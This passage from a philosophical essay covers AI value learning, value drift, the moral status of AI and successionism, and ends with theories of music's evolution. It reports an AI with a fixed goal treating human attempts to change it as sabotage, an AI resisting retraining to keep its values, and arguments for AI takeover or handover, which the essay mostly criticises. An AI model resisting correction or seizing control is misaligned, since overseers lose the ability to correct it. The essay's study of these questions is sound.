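Dearnaley finds fault with several remedies. An AI could not leave human values alone, since almost everything it did would influence them. If it used the values people held just before it was built, it would have little guidance on technologies they had never encountered. Averaging values over a long period would only slow the change. He does keep the remedy of ignoring wants that someone has created by damaging a person, for example through addiction, terror or lies. This would rule out crude manipulation but not gentle persuasion.

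A commenter suggested that a well-designed AI would see the danger and fix people's ultimate goals, letting them change only their minds about how to reach them. A man could still stop despising another race under this rule, because he may have learned that he was wrong about its members. Dearnaley replied that people's goals do not divide so neatly into ultimate goals and the means to them. Many Christians have the ultimate goal of becoming better Christians, which means changing what they want.

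### Editing out psychopathy and the hatred of enemies

Dearnaley uses two thought experiments to test how an AI might handle changes to human nature. In the first, he supposes that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people, and that doctors can prevent it by editing infants' genes. Most people fear psychopaths and would be glad if no more were born. Most psychopaths see nothing wrong with themselves, and they do well among trusting people. An AI that weighed everyone's wishes would probably side with the majority. Dearnaley thinks the gene editing would go ahead, and he approves of it with some discomfort.

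Within a few generations, the edit would have removed both the condition and the people who objected to removing it. Everyone might then agree that the edit had been a good idea, but their agreement would be poor evidence, because a government that edited out the love of freedom could expect the same approval.

The second thought experiment concerns people's capacity to see enemies as less than human, which makes killing easier in war. Almost everyone condemns it in peacetime, but a country that removed it from its own citizens might lose to one that had not. Dearnaley therefore imagines a version that lets people dehumanise only a group that has clearly dehumanised others first. If everyone had this version, nobody would dehumanise first, and people who had it would be only slightly slower to fight unaltered enemies. Dearnaley notes that a massive misunderstanding or successful disinformation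 could still set it off. This is a serious weakness, because governments at war often tell their citizens that the enemy started it.

### Dearnaley's compromise

Dearnaley then imagines the final meeting before engineers switch on a superintelligent value learner whose goal nobody will be able to change. In this scenario, he has already argued unsuccessfully that people are not ready. He tentatively proposes that the AI should serve the current values of the evolved, sapient species concerned, and break any remaining ties using that species' evolved instinctive values.

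He also limits which changes to people's values count. A genetic change counts only if the altered people would be at least as genetically fit as an evolved population in some natural habitat, using Stone Age technology. The habitat need not be in Africa, or even on Earth. If a change fails this test, the AI must follow the values people would have had without it. Changes that implants make to people's values would almost never count, although people could use implants for other purposes.

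Dearnaley argues that simply editing out psychopathy would fail the standard, because psychopaths could reappear and prosper among people with no defence against them. The AI would therefore have to keep giving weight to the wishes of a minority that no longer existed. The edit would pass if it also made everyone good at recognising and avoiding psychopaths. The conditional version of dehumanisation would pass as well, because he expects tribes that had it to outcompete the others.

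Dearnaley chose this condition partly because people who could live by hunting and gathering could rebuild after a collapse of civilisation. The condition also limits change without tying the future to today's genes. But it selects values by their effect on reproductive success. It would rule out an edit that made people kinder to strangers and slightly less fertile, and might allow one that made them readier to exterminate their neighbours. Tying an AI to evolved fitness could stop human values drifting without end, but it might also block some of the changes most worth making.

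### Do AI systems deserve moral concern?

Dearnaley also uses evolution to argue that people should not normally give AI systems moral weight. He regards an AI as a tool, like a beaver's dam, which evolution has shaped for the beaver's benefit.

1. Fairness and respect for others' rights evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, which pursue their own interests and can become allies.
2. Engineers could, in principle, build an AI that cared only about human well-being and would refuse rights if people offered them.
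3. Giving rights to a powerful AI that did not care about people could help it take over.
4. So treating AI systems like evolved beings is a dangerous mistake.

Dearnaley compares a well-designed AI to the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants to be eaten. In his view, a human mind copied into a computer would still deserve moral weight, because evolution produced that mind. He clarified in the comments that he does not rule out moral weight for AI. His framework is neutral about weak systems. He cautiously supports moral weight for systems near human ability that behave like people, if nobody can build a safer kind. He opposes building superhuman systems that are not well aligned, unless much more capable aligned ones could control them.

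The first step explains why people have moral feelings, but not who deserves moral treatment. One commenter held that a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of how the being came to exist, even when that is inconvenient. Dearnaley deliberately leaves suffering out because selection depends on how another being responds to one's actions, not on what it feels. He calls his conclusion practical advice for avoiding extinction, and that advice does not settle whether it is wrong to make an AI suffer.

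The danger is real, but people can limit it without deciding that AI systems do not matter. The commenter pointed out that respecting other people's rights does not require anyone to accept a substantial risk of being killed. People could store a dangerous AI without running it until they knew how to treat it well. To stop an AI from gaining votes by copying itself, they could give all its copies one share between them. Dearnaley sees the same problem with copies of human minds, so copying is no reason to exclude AI in particular.

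If some AI systems matter morally, training them may also sometimes be wrong. Engineers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting its internal connections, and Carlsmith worries that it might acquire values during training that it did not want to lose. Further training could then resemble brainwashing. He thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind if nothing else would stop him from killing children, but not to do this to a harmless neighbour who liked stacking paperclips. By the same reasoning, people might be justified in altering an AI that threatened them, but not in turning it into a perfect servant once they were safe.

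### Lewis on ruling later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis objected to the whole project of reshaping human nature. Carlsmith discusses the book because he thinks advanced AI could soon make this possible, and he gives roughly the following argument.

1. Whenever people gain power over nature, some people gain power over others.
2. Power over how minds develop is power over later generations.
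3. A generation that could shape human nature completely would decide the values of everyone who came after it, and a small minority would make the decision.
4. That minority would regard morality as something it could manufacture, so only its own impulses would guide it.
5. So the conquest of human nature would be the rule of a few people over all their descendants.

Lewis called these rulers the "conditioners". He believed that cultures everywhere have recognised an objective morality, which he called the Tao. Parents who teach their children this morality are bound by it themselves. Lewis compared such parents to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

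Carlsmith rejects the fourth step because people who think their values are products of nature can still love joy and hate cruelty, and can refuse to create cruel descendants on those grounds. He also denies that shaping a future person's values always makes that person a slave. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy, and chooses Bob. Nobody has altered Alice against her will, since she never existed. Bob acts on his own motives and is glad to be alive, even though his creator knew what he would choose. Every person's character has causes, and the fact that someone's decision helped cause Bob's does not make him less free. Lewis's view implies that without objective morality, even ordinary parents would be tyrants.

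This answers the charge of slavery well, but the third step does not depend on that charge. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could be a tyrant, though none of the copies would complain. One person would have made a choice that belonged to many, and nobody left would want to undo it. Leaving everything to chance would not be neutral, because natural processes also produced smallpox and dementia, and other people would still be trying to influence the future. Carlsmith therefore wants civilisation to become much wiser, and its decisions fairer and more inclusive, before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. He also thinks that when we influence people who already exist, it matters whether they consent, understand what is happening and can refuse, and whether we give them arguments or rewire their brains.

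### Lock-in, drift and small steps

Value lock-in, the permanent fixing of one set of values, would stop an AI and its users from changing each other's aims without limit, but it would also preserve mistakes. Lewis was grateful that Plato and Locke had lacked the power to impose their theories of education, and future people may feel the same about today's reformers. Dearnaley points out that present values have not caught up even with present technology and still include prejudices that many people regret. If people built an AI with a fixed goal and later regretted it, the AI would treat their attempts to change the goal as sabotage. He calls this a "posthumous veto".

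The opposite policy is to let values drift. The result might be wonderful in ways nobody can now imagine, but people could also lose love or curiosity without deciding to. Dearnaley would worry less if humanity had spread to many stars, because settlements would drift in different directions and any given value might survive in some of them. But he expects people to change themselves much faster than they can travel between stars.

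Small steps can add up to a large change even if each generation approves its own. Suppose a population's values move one unit in a random direction each generation, and everyone accepts a change of that size. The typical distance from the starting point after *n* generations is √*n* units, or 10 units after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000. With steps half as large, values would still typically move 10 units, but over 400 generations. To keep them close to the start, something has to pull them back. If each generation undid a tenth of the accumulated change before taking its own step, the typical distance would level off at about 2.3 units. Real changes often have reasons behind them, so they need not be random, but a persuasive AI could also push values steadily in one direction.

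Dearnaley's appeal to evolved instincts is one way to set such a standard. Another is to allow a change in values only if earlier generations would also have approved of it once they understood the reasons. Dearnaley hopes that values will change only for reasons of this kind. Requiring that approval could allow the abolition of slavery, if good arguments would have persuaded slave owners, but it would also rule out some improvements that earlier generations could never have accepted.

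Present values may be the only standard anyone can use. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that any values bind people regardless of what they care about, and sees no reason for people to judge by values they do not yet have. He also doubts that there is a rich set of universal human values, since some political disagreements seem permanent. But his view does not lead to locking in present values, because those values include some openness to change. Someone who becomes a parent or trains as a doctor expects to care about different things afterwards. If earlier generations had foreseen today's attitudes to sex and war, they might have prevented changes that people now welcome.

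Blackford thinks radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond their present limits, differs from these changes in one important way, because nobody has yet been through it. New parents can learn from other parents. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and pausing to take stock, and he wants any change to protect people's empathy and social bonds.

This is the most workable of the approaches, because people can begin without agreeing on a final definition of human values. Its weakness is that people who have already changed would do the reviews, and as the psychopathy example shows, they might have lost the ability to see what was wrong. The reviews would be more reliable if the changes were reversible and if some people stayed unchanged and could speak for what the others had given up.

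Moving slowly may sacrifice little if the future is long. Dearnaley compares building superintelligent AI in 10 years, at a 10 per cent risk of extinction, with building it in 110 years, at a 5 per cent risk. He assumes civilisation would then spread across the galaxy, so the total human life lived by any date would grow roughly with the cube of time. Over a million years, the century's delay would reduce the total by about 0.03 per cent, while the lower risk would raise the expected total by more than 5 per cent. The same reasoning supports delaying permanent changes to human nature until people understand them better. The argument gives little weight to people alive now, many of whom would die during the wait, and depends on rival countries keeping an agreement for a hundred years.

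## Preserving human beings or preserving what they value

After a century's delay, people would still have to decide whether to keep human beings or the things human beings care about. Suppose doctors edited curiosity out of everyone's genes. A thousand years later, ten billion people eat well, love their families and feel content, but nobody wonders about anything that has no practical use. Now suppose that the last human being died long ago, and that conscious machines tell jokes, fall in love and write plays. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of human beings should prefer the incurious people, while someone who cares mainly about what human beings value might prefer the machines.

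If the machines had killed everyone, almost any moral view would condemn them, however good their plays were. To see whether the end of humanity would be bad in itself, suppose instead that people freely stopped having children and died in old age. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes three views of human extinction in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a peaceful and voluntary end need not be bad. On "further-loss" views, it would also be bad that nobody came afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us.

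In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave one reason to expect a further loss. He argued that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Machines could take over some of these projects, such as proving a theorem that a mathematician had left unproved, but they would have no use for a cure for breast cancer or a grandmother's recipes.

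### Incurious people and joking machines

Curiosity is probably an adaptation, because it is much older than human beings. In 1950, Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, and the monkeys learned to take it apart without any reward. A population that lost the urge to explore could survive as long as its environment stayed the same, or as long as someone else detected new diseases for it.

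On Hull's account, the incurious people would still be human, but they might not stay content. If Buss is right that selection gave people envy and a habit of getting used to what they have, keeping the population content would require altering those traits too. Each change would leave human beings alive but remove something else that many people now value.

The evolutionary account gives little reason to expect love or humour in minds with a quite different history. But AI systems now learn from human writing, so they can acquire much of what people teach one another. If Heyes is right that language and mindreading are products of culture, those abilities may pass to machines fairly easily. Pleasures that depend on an inherited body, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of a hand, may be harder to pass on.

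It would also be hard to find out whether the machines enjoyed their jokes. In 2009 Marina Davila Ross and her colleagues tickled young apes and human babies, and found that the similarities between their laughs matched the species' family tree. Gorillas and humans therefore probably inherited laughter from a common ancestor, which is some evidence that a tickled gorilla is amused. A machine that has learned from millions of human jokes could laugh in the right places without being amused. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "gaming problem". Behaviour that is evidence of feeling in an animal is weaker evidence in a system that learned it by copying people.

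### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, even if one has a brain of living cells and the other runs on silicon chips. In Bostrom's view, a machine matters for its own sake if it is conscious and its life can go well or badly for it, but not merely because it is intelligent.

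The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that silicon could be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a man's brain cells one at a time with chips that do exactly what the cells did. His behaviour never changes, and he still says that he sees red. If his experience had faded along the way, he would be completely wrong about it while otherwise thinking clearly, which Chalmers found implausible. Another philosopher, John Searle, doubted that running the right program could ever be enough for consciousness. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he thought a simulated brain need not feel anything.

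Even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, their principle about how to treat minds does not imply that people may replace one kind of mind with another. All children have the same moral status, but nobody may exchange a couple's daughter for an equally happy girl. Anyone who thinks replacement is acceptable must also argue that minds matter only for the amount of good they contain.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

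G. A. Cohen, a Marxist who held few other conservative views, rejected that claim in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this bias with an invented story in which Michelangelo, having finished his *David*, realises that he could use the same rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Cohen would have him leave *David* alone, because someone who valued the statue only for how beautiful it was would not really value the statue itself.

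Cohen also thought that people can value a thing for its connection with them, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress though she could replace it with a finer one. Both kinds of value apply to human beings, because they are valuable creatures and because, as Cohen put it, they "are us". He would not have wanted genetic engineers to eliminate all our bad features, even envy, partly because they belong to the package that people cherish.

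This avoids a problem for many defenders of human nature, who have to explain why anyone should respect the results of a blind process. Cohen's argument does not depend on evolution having had good aims, and if our ancestors had evolved differently, that other nature would have been worth keeping instead.

Pugh and colleagues point out that future people do not yet exist, so it is unclear what Cohen's bias would protect in later generations. Hull's view of species offers an answer that they do not consider. If humanity is a lineage, it is a particular thing that already exists and can end. Even a peaceful extinction, in which people simply stopped having children, would then destroy something old and irreplaceable.

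### How far Cohen's argument counts against enhancement

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the bias, although people should still regret what they had lost, and that justice always overrides it. Pugh and colleagues use his view of justice to defend some enhancements, because he thought justice should counteract bad luck, and being born with few talents is bad luck. They add that if moral enhancement were the only way to prevent human extinction, people would have to accept it for the sake of preserving humanity.

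Some enhancements conserve what people value. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man, Charles, whose marriage to Charlotte is failing because of his extreme envy. Therapy has not helped, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. He gives up a trait that Cohen might have wanted humanity to keep, but he does so to save his marriage. Drugs that slowed ageing would similarly preserve people's memories, hearing and strength for longer.

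Pugh and colleagues also distinguish changes that respect a thing's history from changes that break with it. Cohen's example of something worth conserving was All Souls College in Oxford, which has installed plumbing and electricity and is still recognisably itself. A glass tower in the middle of its main quad would break with its history, even if it took a century to build. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that making all new babies female might count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view gives a reason to reject this, because it would break so sharply with human life as it has been.

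Pugh and colleagues admit that "organic" change is hard to define. Their distinction between improving something and replacing it is more convincing. A parent who loves a child completely can still hope that she will become less selfish, but would not hope to exchange her for a better child. Cohen's argument therefore counts much more strongly against replacing humanity than against enhancing people.

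One of Cohen's own examples is harder to classify. He imagined a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". Chalmers used almost the same process to argue that the man's mind would survive it. They may both be right, because a man could keep his mind and still lose something he valued about being flesh. But most people gladly accept artificial hips, so feelings about artificial parts seem to depend on the part, and perhaps on how familiar the operation is.

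### Williams and the charge of speciesism

In 1970 the psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for prejudice against other species, and Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a being's species, like a person's race, does not make its pain matter less. Defenders of human superiority usually appeal to intelligence or language, but some human beings, such as newborn babies, have less of these than a pig. Someone who thinks the babies still matter more seems to be relying on species alone.

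The English philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that many people rely on species alone but denied that this was a mistake. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he argued that human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People can therefore care especially about human beings without claiming any cosmic importance for them. He also thought the comparison with racism failed. Racists seldom stop at "he's white" and instead support their preference with false claims about ability or character. People who rescue someone openly give "It's a human being" as their reason and do not feel that it needs support.

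Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who understand us well, have allowed for their own biases, and conclude that the world would be better without human beings. He thought that someone who heard their arguments could properly ask, "Which side are you on?", and that a person who helped the aliens would be betraying humanity even if they had calculated correctly. He did not think that loyalty excused cruelty to animals, since concern for animals is itself a human value.

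Singer could reply that a racist might also say "they are us" and claim to need no further reason. Williams's point about false claims does not fully answer this, because a racist could drop the claims and keep the loyalty. A better answer is that loyalty justifies some acts and not others. People may defend their nation without thinking that foreigners' pain counts for less, but they may not conquer their neighbours to make room for their own children. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to die out, and perhaps refusing to build successors that would threaten us, but not torturing a conscious machine or exterminating peaceful aliens.

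### The dispute over successionism

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave the name "successionism" to the view that AI or other successors may rightly replace humanity. One of its best-known advocates is the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in 2025. According to a Wired report, he thinks advanced AI should aim at a mind so powerful and wise that people would be glad for it, rather than humans, to "determine the future path of life itself". Faggella expects such a mind to have more moral value than all of humanity because it would be more intelligent and better able to survive. That does not follow, since a virus may survive longer than a person without having more moral value.

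Others attach the condition that the machines be conscious. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode whose title says that we should step aside if they are. Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone from Darwinian life to minds that design their own successors. On this view the great tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more varied future. This is a further-loss view of a sort, but Rees worries about the loss of possible minds, which need not include human ones.

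Sigal Samuel's Vox article on the successionists describes a second symposium, held in New York, where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps human beings flourish. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Critch has estimated that about 10 per cent of people in the AI industry are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, people who build AI are far more likely than the public to hold such views.

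Dan Hendrycks previously warned that selection would favour selfish AI systems, but he thinks kindness is a more dangerous motive than selfishness. In his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he attacks total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

1. The welfare of conscious beings matters equally, whatever they are made of.
2. The best future is the one with the greatest total welfare.
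3. Machines could produce far more welfare than human beings from the same resources.
4. So the best future would give nearly all resources to machines.

Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman call such machines "super-beneficiaries", and in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" they consider a compromise in which the machines get 99.99 per cent of resources and human beings get the rest. If civilisation grew to command a billion times today's resources, the human share would still be 100,000 times what people have now. Hendrycks objects that nobody can control events precisely enough to guarantee that share, and that a utilitarian forced to choose would choose the machines.

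Suppose, for example, that if people keep control, future humans will enjoy 60 units of welfare. If people hand power to machines, there will be 100 units, almost all of them enjoyed by the machines, and a one-in-five chance that humans die out. A total utilitarian who is sure of these figures will hand over power, because human extinction would remove only about 0.01 of the 100 units. But if the utilitarian thinks the machines are only 50 per cent likely to be conscious, their expected welfare falls to about 50, and keeping people in control is better. Utilitarians can therefore oppose succession, but only while they doubt that the machines would be conscious and happy, and this dependence on doubt is what worries Hendrycks.

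His evidence about the people who run AI companies is weaker. Much of it concerns shared houses, marriages, and ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources. He grants that possibly none of them would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This fits ordinary feelings about parents and children, but it needs to explain why shared species is a legitimate connection and shared race is not. It may also fail to rule out replacing humans with machines. If a machine's welfare counted for only a ten-thousandth as much as a neighbour's, but the machine had a million times as much welfare, it would still count a hundred times as much as the neighbour. A millionfold gain would also outweigh Cohen's bias if that bias merely gave extra weight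 to what already exists. People who want to rule out replacement need a firmer principle, such as that nobody may take away what others need to live, however much good it would do elsewhere.

### Handing over control

In late 2026 much of the argument was about power. Human beings might survive under an AI that made every important decision, somewhat like the contented people who had lost their curiosity. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, has published a case for handing decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and change their minds. The case is that such systems would decide better than people on many important matters, and that a future fixed to roughly today's values would probably miss almost everything of value. The piece also covers the worry that the systems might discover moral truths that people would find alien.

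In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people she met in San Francisco regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One of them, who works at a leading AI company, did not prefer it but thought it was better than everyone dying. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the idea that he or his company supported a handover to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) replied on 5 December that such support was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company.

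A handover to AI would keep human beings alive, but it might end their say in what happens to their own group, which people have valued since long before there were governments. It could also be impossible to reverse, and someone who trusts an AI's judgement more than any politician's might still want to be able to dismiss it.

### Transformed or replaced

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word "successionism" describes people who want wholly separate machines to displace us, like an invasive species on an island, but leaves out a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves. People in this larger group hope to merge with machines or copy their minds into computers, and many strongly object to AI successors. Torres counts much of this group among the pro-extinctionists, because the result would still be a world without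 our biological species.

Some of these people say that unmodified humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it wholly implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and we would be using resources they wanted. Bostrom's competition scenarios support this fear. But people spend money on old dogs, national parks and relatives who will never repay them, so the outcome would depend on whether posthumans kept such attachments, and on whether the law protected human property if they did not.

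Torres is right that people can oppose AI successors without being committed to preserving human beings as they are. But calling transformation "extinction" obscures an important difference between transforming people and replacing them. If a woman copied her mind into a computer and the copy remembered her childhood and still loved her brother, much that she cared about would continue, whereas a separate machine would have no such connection with her. The difference matters morally only if the transformation is voluntary, and people would be much less free to refuse it if refusing meant they could no longer earn a living.

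### Does evolution endorse succession?

Some successionists appeal to evolution directly. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, wrote that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will replace us. He thought we should welcome these "children of our minds". In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who had defended the heritability of values, responded as though Musk had revealed what he really believed.

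The argument from evolution has roughly four steps.

1. Evolution has produced more and more capable forms of life.
2. AI will be more capable and adaptable than human beings.
3. So AI is the next stage of evolution.
4. People should not resist the next stage of evolution.

David Shapiro used to believe in succession and now rejects it, but in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) he finds the second step compelling. He follows the physicist Max Tegmark, who divided life into three kinds: organisms whose genes largely fix what they do; human beings, who can also learn; and machines that could both learn and redesign their own hardware. Nothing in physics makes human beings the limit of what is possible.

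The first step is much weaker. Selection favours whatever reproduces, and most living things are still bacteria. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts but lost their own, because a worm living in another animal's intestine does not need one. Gould pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so even random changes would have made the most complex species more complex over time. Big brains are one result among millions, and selection is not directed towards them.

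The third step treats a change of species as a further stage in the same family. Machines would not inherit human genes, so their relatedness to us, Hamilton's *r*, would be zero. His condition for the spread of a gene for helping, *rb* > *c*, then fails whenever helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, however much the machines gain. Selection would remove a tendency to make way for them. This does not show that people should resist, but it means they cannot appeal to evolution to justify stepping aside.

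The fourth step assumes that whatever evolution produces is good, which would make lethal jealousy good too if Buss is right about it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, adds that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. That advice is needed only if resistance might succeed, in which case succession is not inevitable and people need a reason not to resist.

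Sutton also compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off if it misbehaved. When asked whether he would accept being wiped out, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". He is right that parental love does not depend on DNA, since people love adopted children. But parents who accept that their children will outlive them do not accept being killed by them, and they spend years teaching their children not to hurt people. The comparison supports handing the future only to minds that have learned to care about those who made them.

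### Is attachment to humanity only a bias?

Successionists can also argue against their opponents that people prefer human beings only because selection gave them that preference. This evolutionary account is doubtful. Selection favoured helping relatives and partners in exchange, and our ancestors' rivals for food and mates were mostly other human beings. A tendency to make sacrifices for any member of the species, with no return, would have benefited those rivals. In Curry's survey, many societies seemed to apply their moral rules mainly to insiders. Loyalty to all humanity looks more like a product of trade, religion, law and argument than an adaptation. By the grading used for claims about function, the claim that it is itself an adaptation is no more than possible.

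People inherit some traits that make such loyalty easier, such as an interest in human faces and a readiness to wince at another's pain. If these traits fully explained the loyalty, the successionist would have to use that explanation to discredit it without also discrediting the belief that happiness is good. Selection could explain that belief at least as well, and the utilitarian case for blissful machines rests on it. Williams would not be troubled in any case, because he never claimed that his loyalty tracked a truth independent of human beings.

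In the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor answers the charge that such loyalty is merely backward. She grants that humanists have wrongly supposed that other living things could not feel, think or matter morally. Successionists present their own view as a further step in correcting that mistake, so that anyone who is uneasy about machines shaping the future looks parochial. Vallor sees the wish to remove human beings from that future as a symptom of something wrong in society. Learning that pigs can suffer gave people a reason to treat pigs better, and very few concluded from it that human beings should die out. Succession is a different kind of change, because it would remove human beings from those whose interests count instead of adding others.

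## Applying every step to one trait: music

Music is a good trait to take through every step because its worth is much less doubtful than its evolved function. Someone who wants human beings to survive and someone who would be content with joking machines could both want music to continue. But Darwin thought that enjoying and producing musical notes were among the least useful human abilities, and biologists still disagree about why people have them.

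### Adaptation or by-product?

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". People like cheesecake because they evolved tastes for fat and sugar, and it contains a lot of both. Pinker thought music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, hearing emotion in a cry and picking out one sound among many. The psychologist William James had expressed a similar view in 1890, writing that music "entered the mind by the back stairs" (quoted in Discover's *Is Music for Wooing, Mothering, Bonding—or Is It Just Auditory Cheesecake*).

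*Origins of music in credible signaling* (Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues, 2021) gives six reasons for doubting this. Birds, whales and other distantly related animals have evolved songs, and every known society has music. Musical structure is complex, and newborn babies respond to rhythm and melody. Some people are tone-deaf but otherwise normal, and people were making flutes at least 40,000 years ago.

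No single reason is decisive, as Mehr and colleagues accept. A by-product can be universal, as the whiteness of bones is. The flutes show that music is old but not what it was for. Newborns have had little time to learn, but they heard sounds in the womb for months, and an ear adapted for speech might also respond to melody. Together the six reasons justify looking for an adaptation, but they do not identify one.

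Geoffrey Miller argued in 2000, as Darwin had, that music evolved as a courtship display. Playing well takes health, skill and years of practice, so women who preferred good musicians would have had healthier children. Miller's example was Jimi Hendrix, who slept with hundreds of admirers and had at least three children before he died at 27. Miller also counted recordings and found that men had made about ten times as much music as women, much of it in early adulthood.

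If he is right, musical ability should develop at puberty, men should be better performers and women should be better judges. Mehr and colleagues find little sign of this. Small children sing, and men and women hear music about equally well. Men may have made more recordings because they had more opportunities. Fifty years ago nearly all professional orchestral players were men, but the best orchestras now have almost as many women as men. A large twin study also found no consistent link between musical ability and reproductive success, but Symons's objection to counting modern people's children applies to it too.

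### Signals and bonds

Mehr and colleagues propose instead that music evolved as a credible signal, hard to fake, in two situations. Groups that sing and dance in close coordination show strangers that their members have spent many hours together, and so would make good allies or dangerous enemies. Wolves howl together to advertise their numbers. Magpie-larks, which sing duets, respond more strongly to recordings of well-coordinated pairs than to recordings of poorly coordinated ones.

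The other signal passes from parents to babies. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours babies who want more attention than their mothers want to give. A baby can see where its mother is looking but not whether she is thinking about something else. If she sings and adjusts the song whenever the baby fusses, she must be paying attention, and she cannot be talking to anyone else.

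There is some evidence for both signals. In one experiment, listeners thought musicians formed a stronger group when the instruments were in time than when one part lagged behind, but not a stronger group than when the timing was scrambled. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts*, a study of five BaYaka women gathering food in the Congo forest, reports that the women were more likely to sing in larger groups, especially among people they knew less well. They were also more likely to sing when carrying their babies.

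A more surprising test involves two rare genetic disorders. Genes from a father gain more than genes from a mother when a baby makes heavy demands on its mother, because her other children may have different fathers. Children with Angelman syndrome lack the effect of certain genes from the mother and demand more, while children with Prader-Willi syndrome lack the effect of certain genes from the father and demand less. If a song shows a child that someone is paying attention, it should satisfy children with Angelman syndrome less than usual and children with Prader-Willi syndrome more. Mehr and colleagues report that people with Angelman syndrome do relax less than others when they hear music, and people with Prader-Willi syndrome relax more. The prediction is impressive, but infants with Prader-Willi syndrome also sleep unusually long and those with Angelman syndrome unusually little, so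 the two groups may differ in how easily they relax with or without music.

Savage, Loui and colleagues (2020), in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, argue that music lets people form bonds in large groups. Monkeys and apes bond by grooming one another, usually in pairs, which takes too long in groups of more than about 20. Singing and dancing let many people bond at once. On this account, people may have invented music before they had any special talent for it, and selection then favoured those who took to it, much as people kept dairy animals before the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common.

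Many experiments have found that people feel closer and cooperate more after moving in time with one another. Savage and colleagues also cite a study in which singers in a choir of more than 80 people reported greater gains in closeness than singers in smaller choirs. Mehr and colleagues reply that participants may guess what the experimenters hope to find. They add that an effect need not be an evolved function. Stroking a pet reduces anxiety, for example, but the habit did not evolve for that purpose. They also ask why selection would not favour people who were unmoved by music and could accept their neighbours' kindness without returning it. Savage and colleagues answer that people who bond with more companions themselves benefit from having more allies.

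Signalling and bonding are supported explanations of music under the grades used earlier for claims about function, while courtship is only a possible one. Signalling and bonding may overlap, and *Love songs and serenades* suggests treating signals between groups as one part of bonding. New proposals are still appearing, such as the suggestion in Podlipniak's (2025) *The role of musical pitch in long-distance defensive signaling* that early humans matched pitch to frighten off rivals from a distance.

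Even if one of these theories is right, Pinker may still be right about most of the music that people want to preserve. Mehr and colleagues agree that many musical inventions are by-products. An adaptation for soothing babies or impressing neighbours could have supplied melody and rhythm, and musicians could have built everything else, including string quartets, over thousands of years.

### Who has music?

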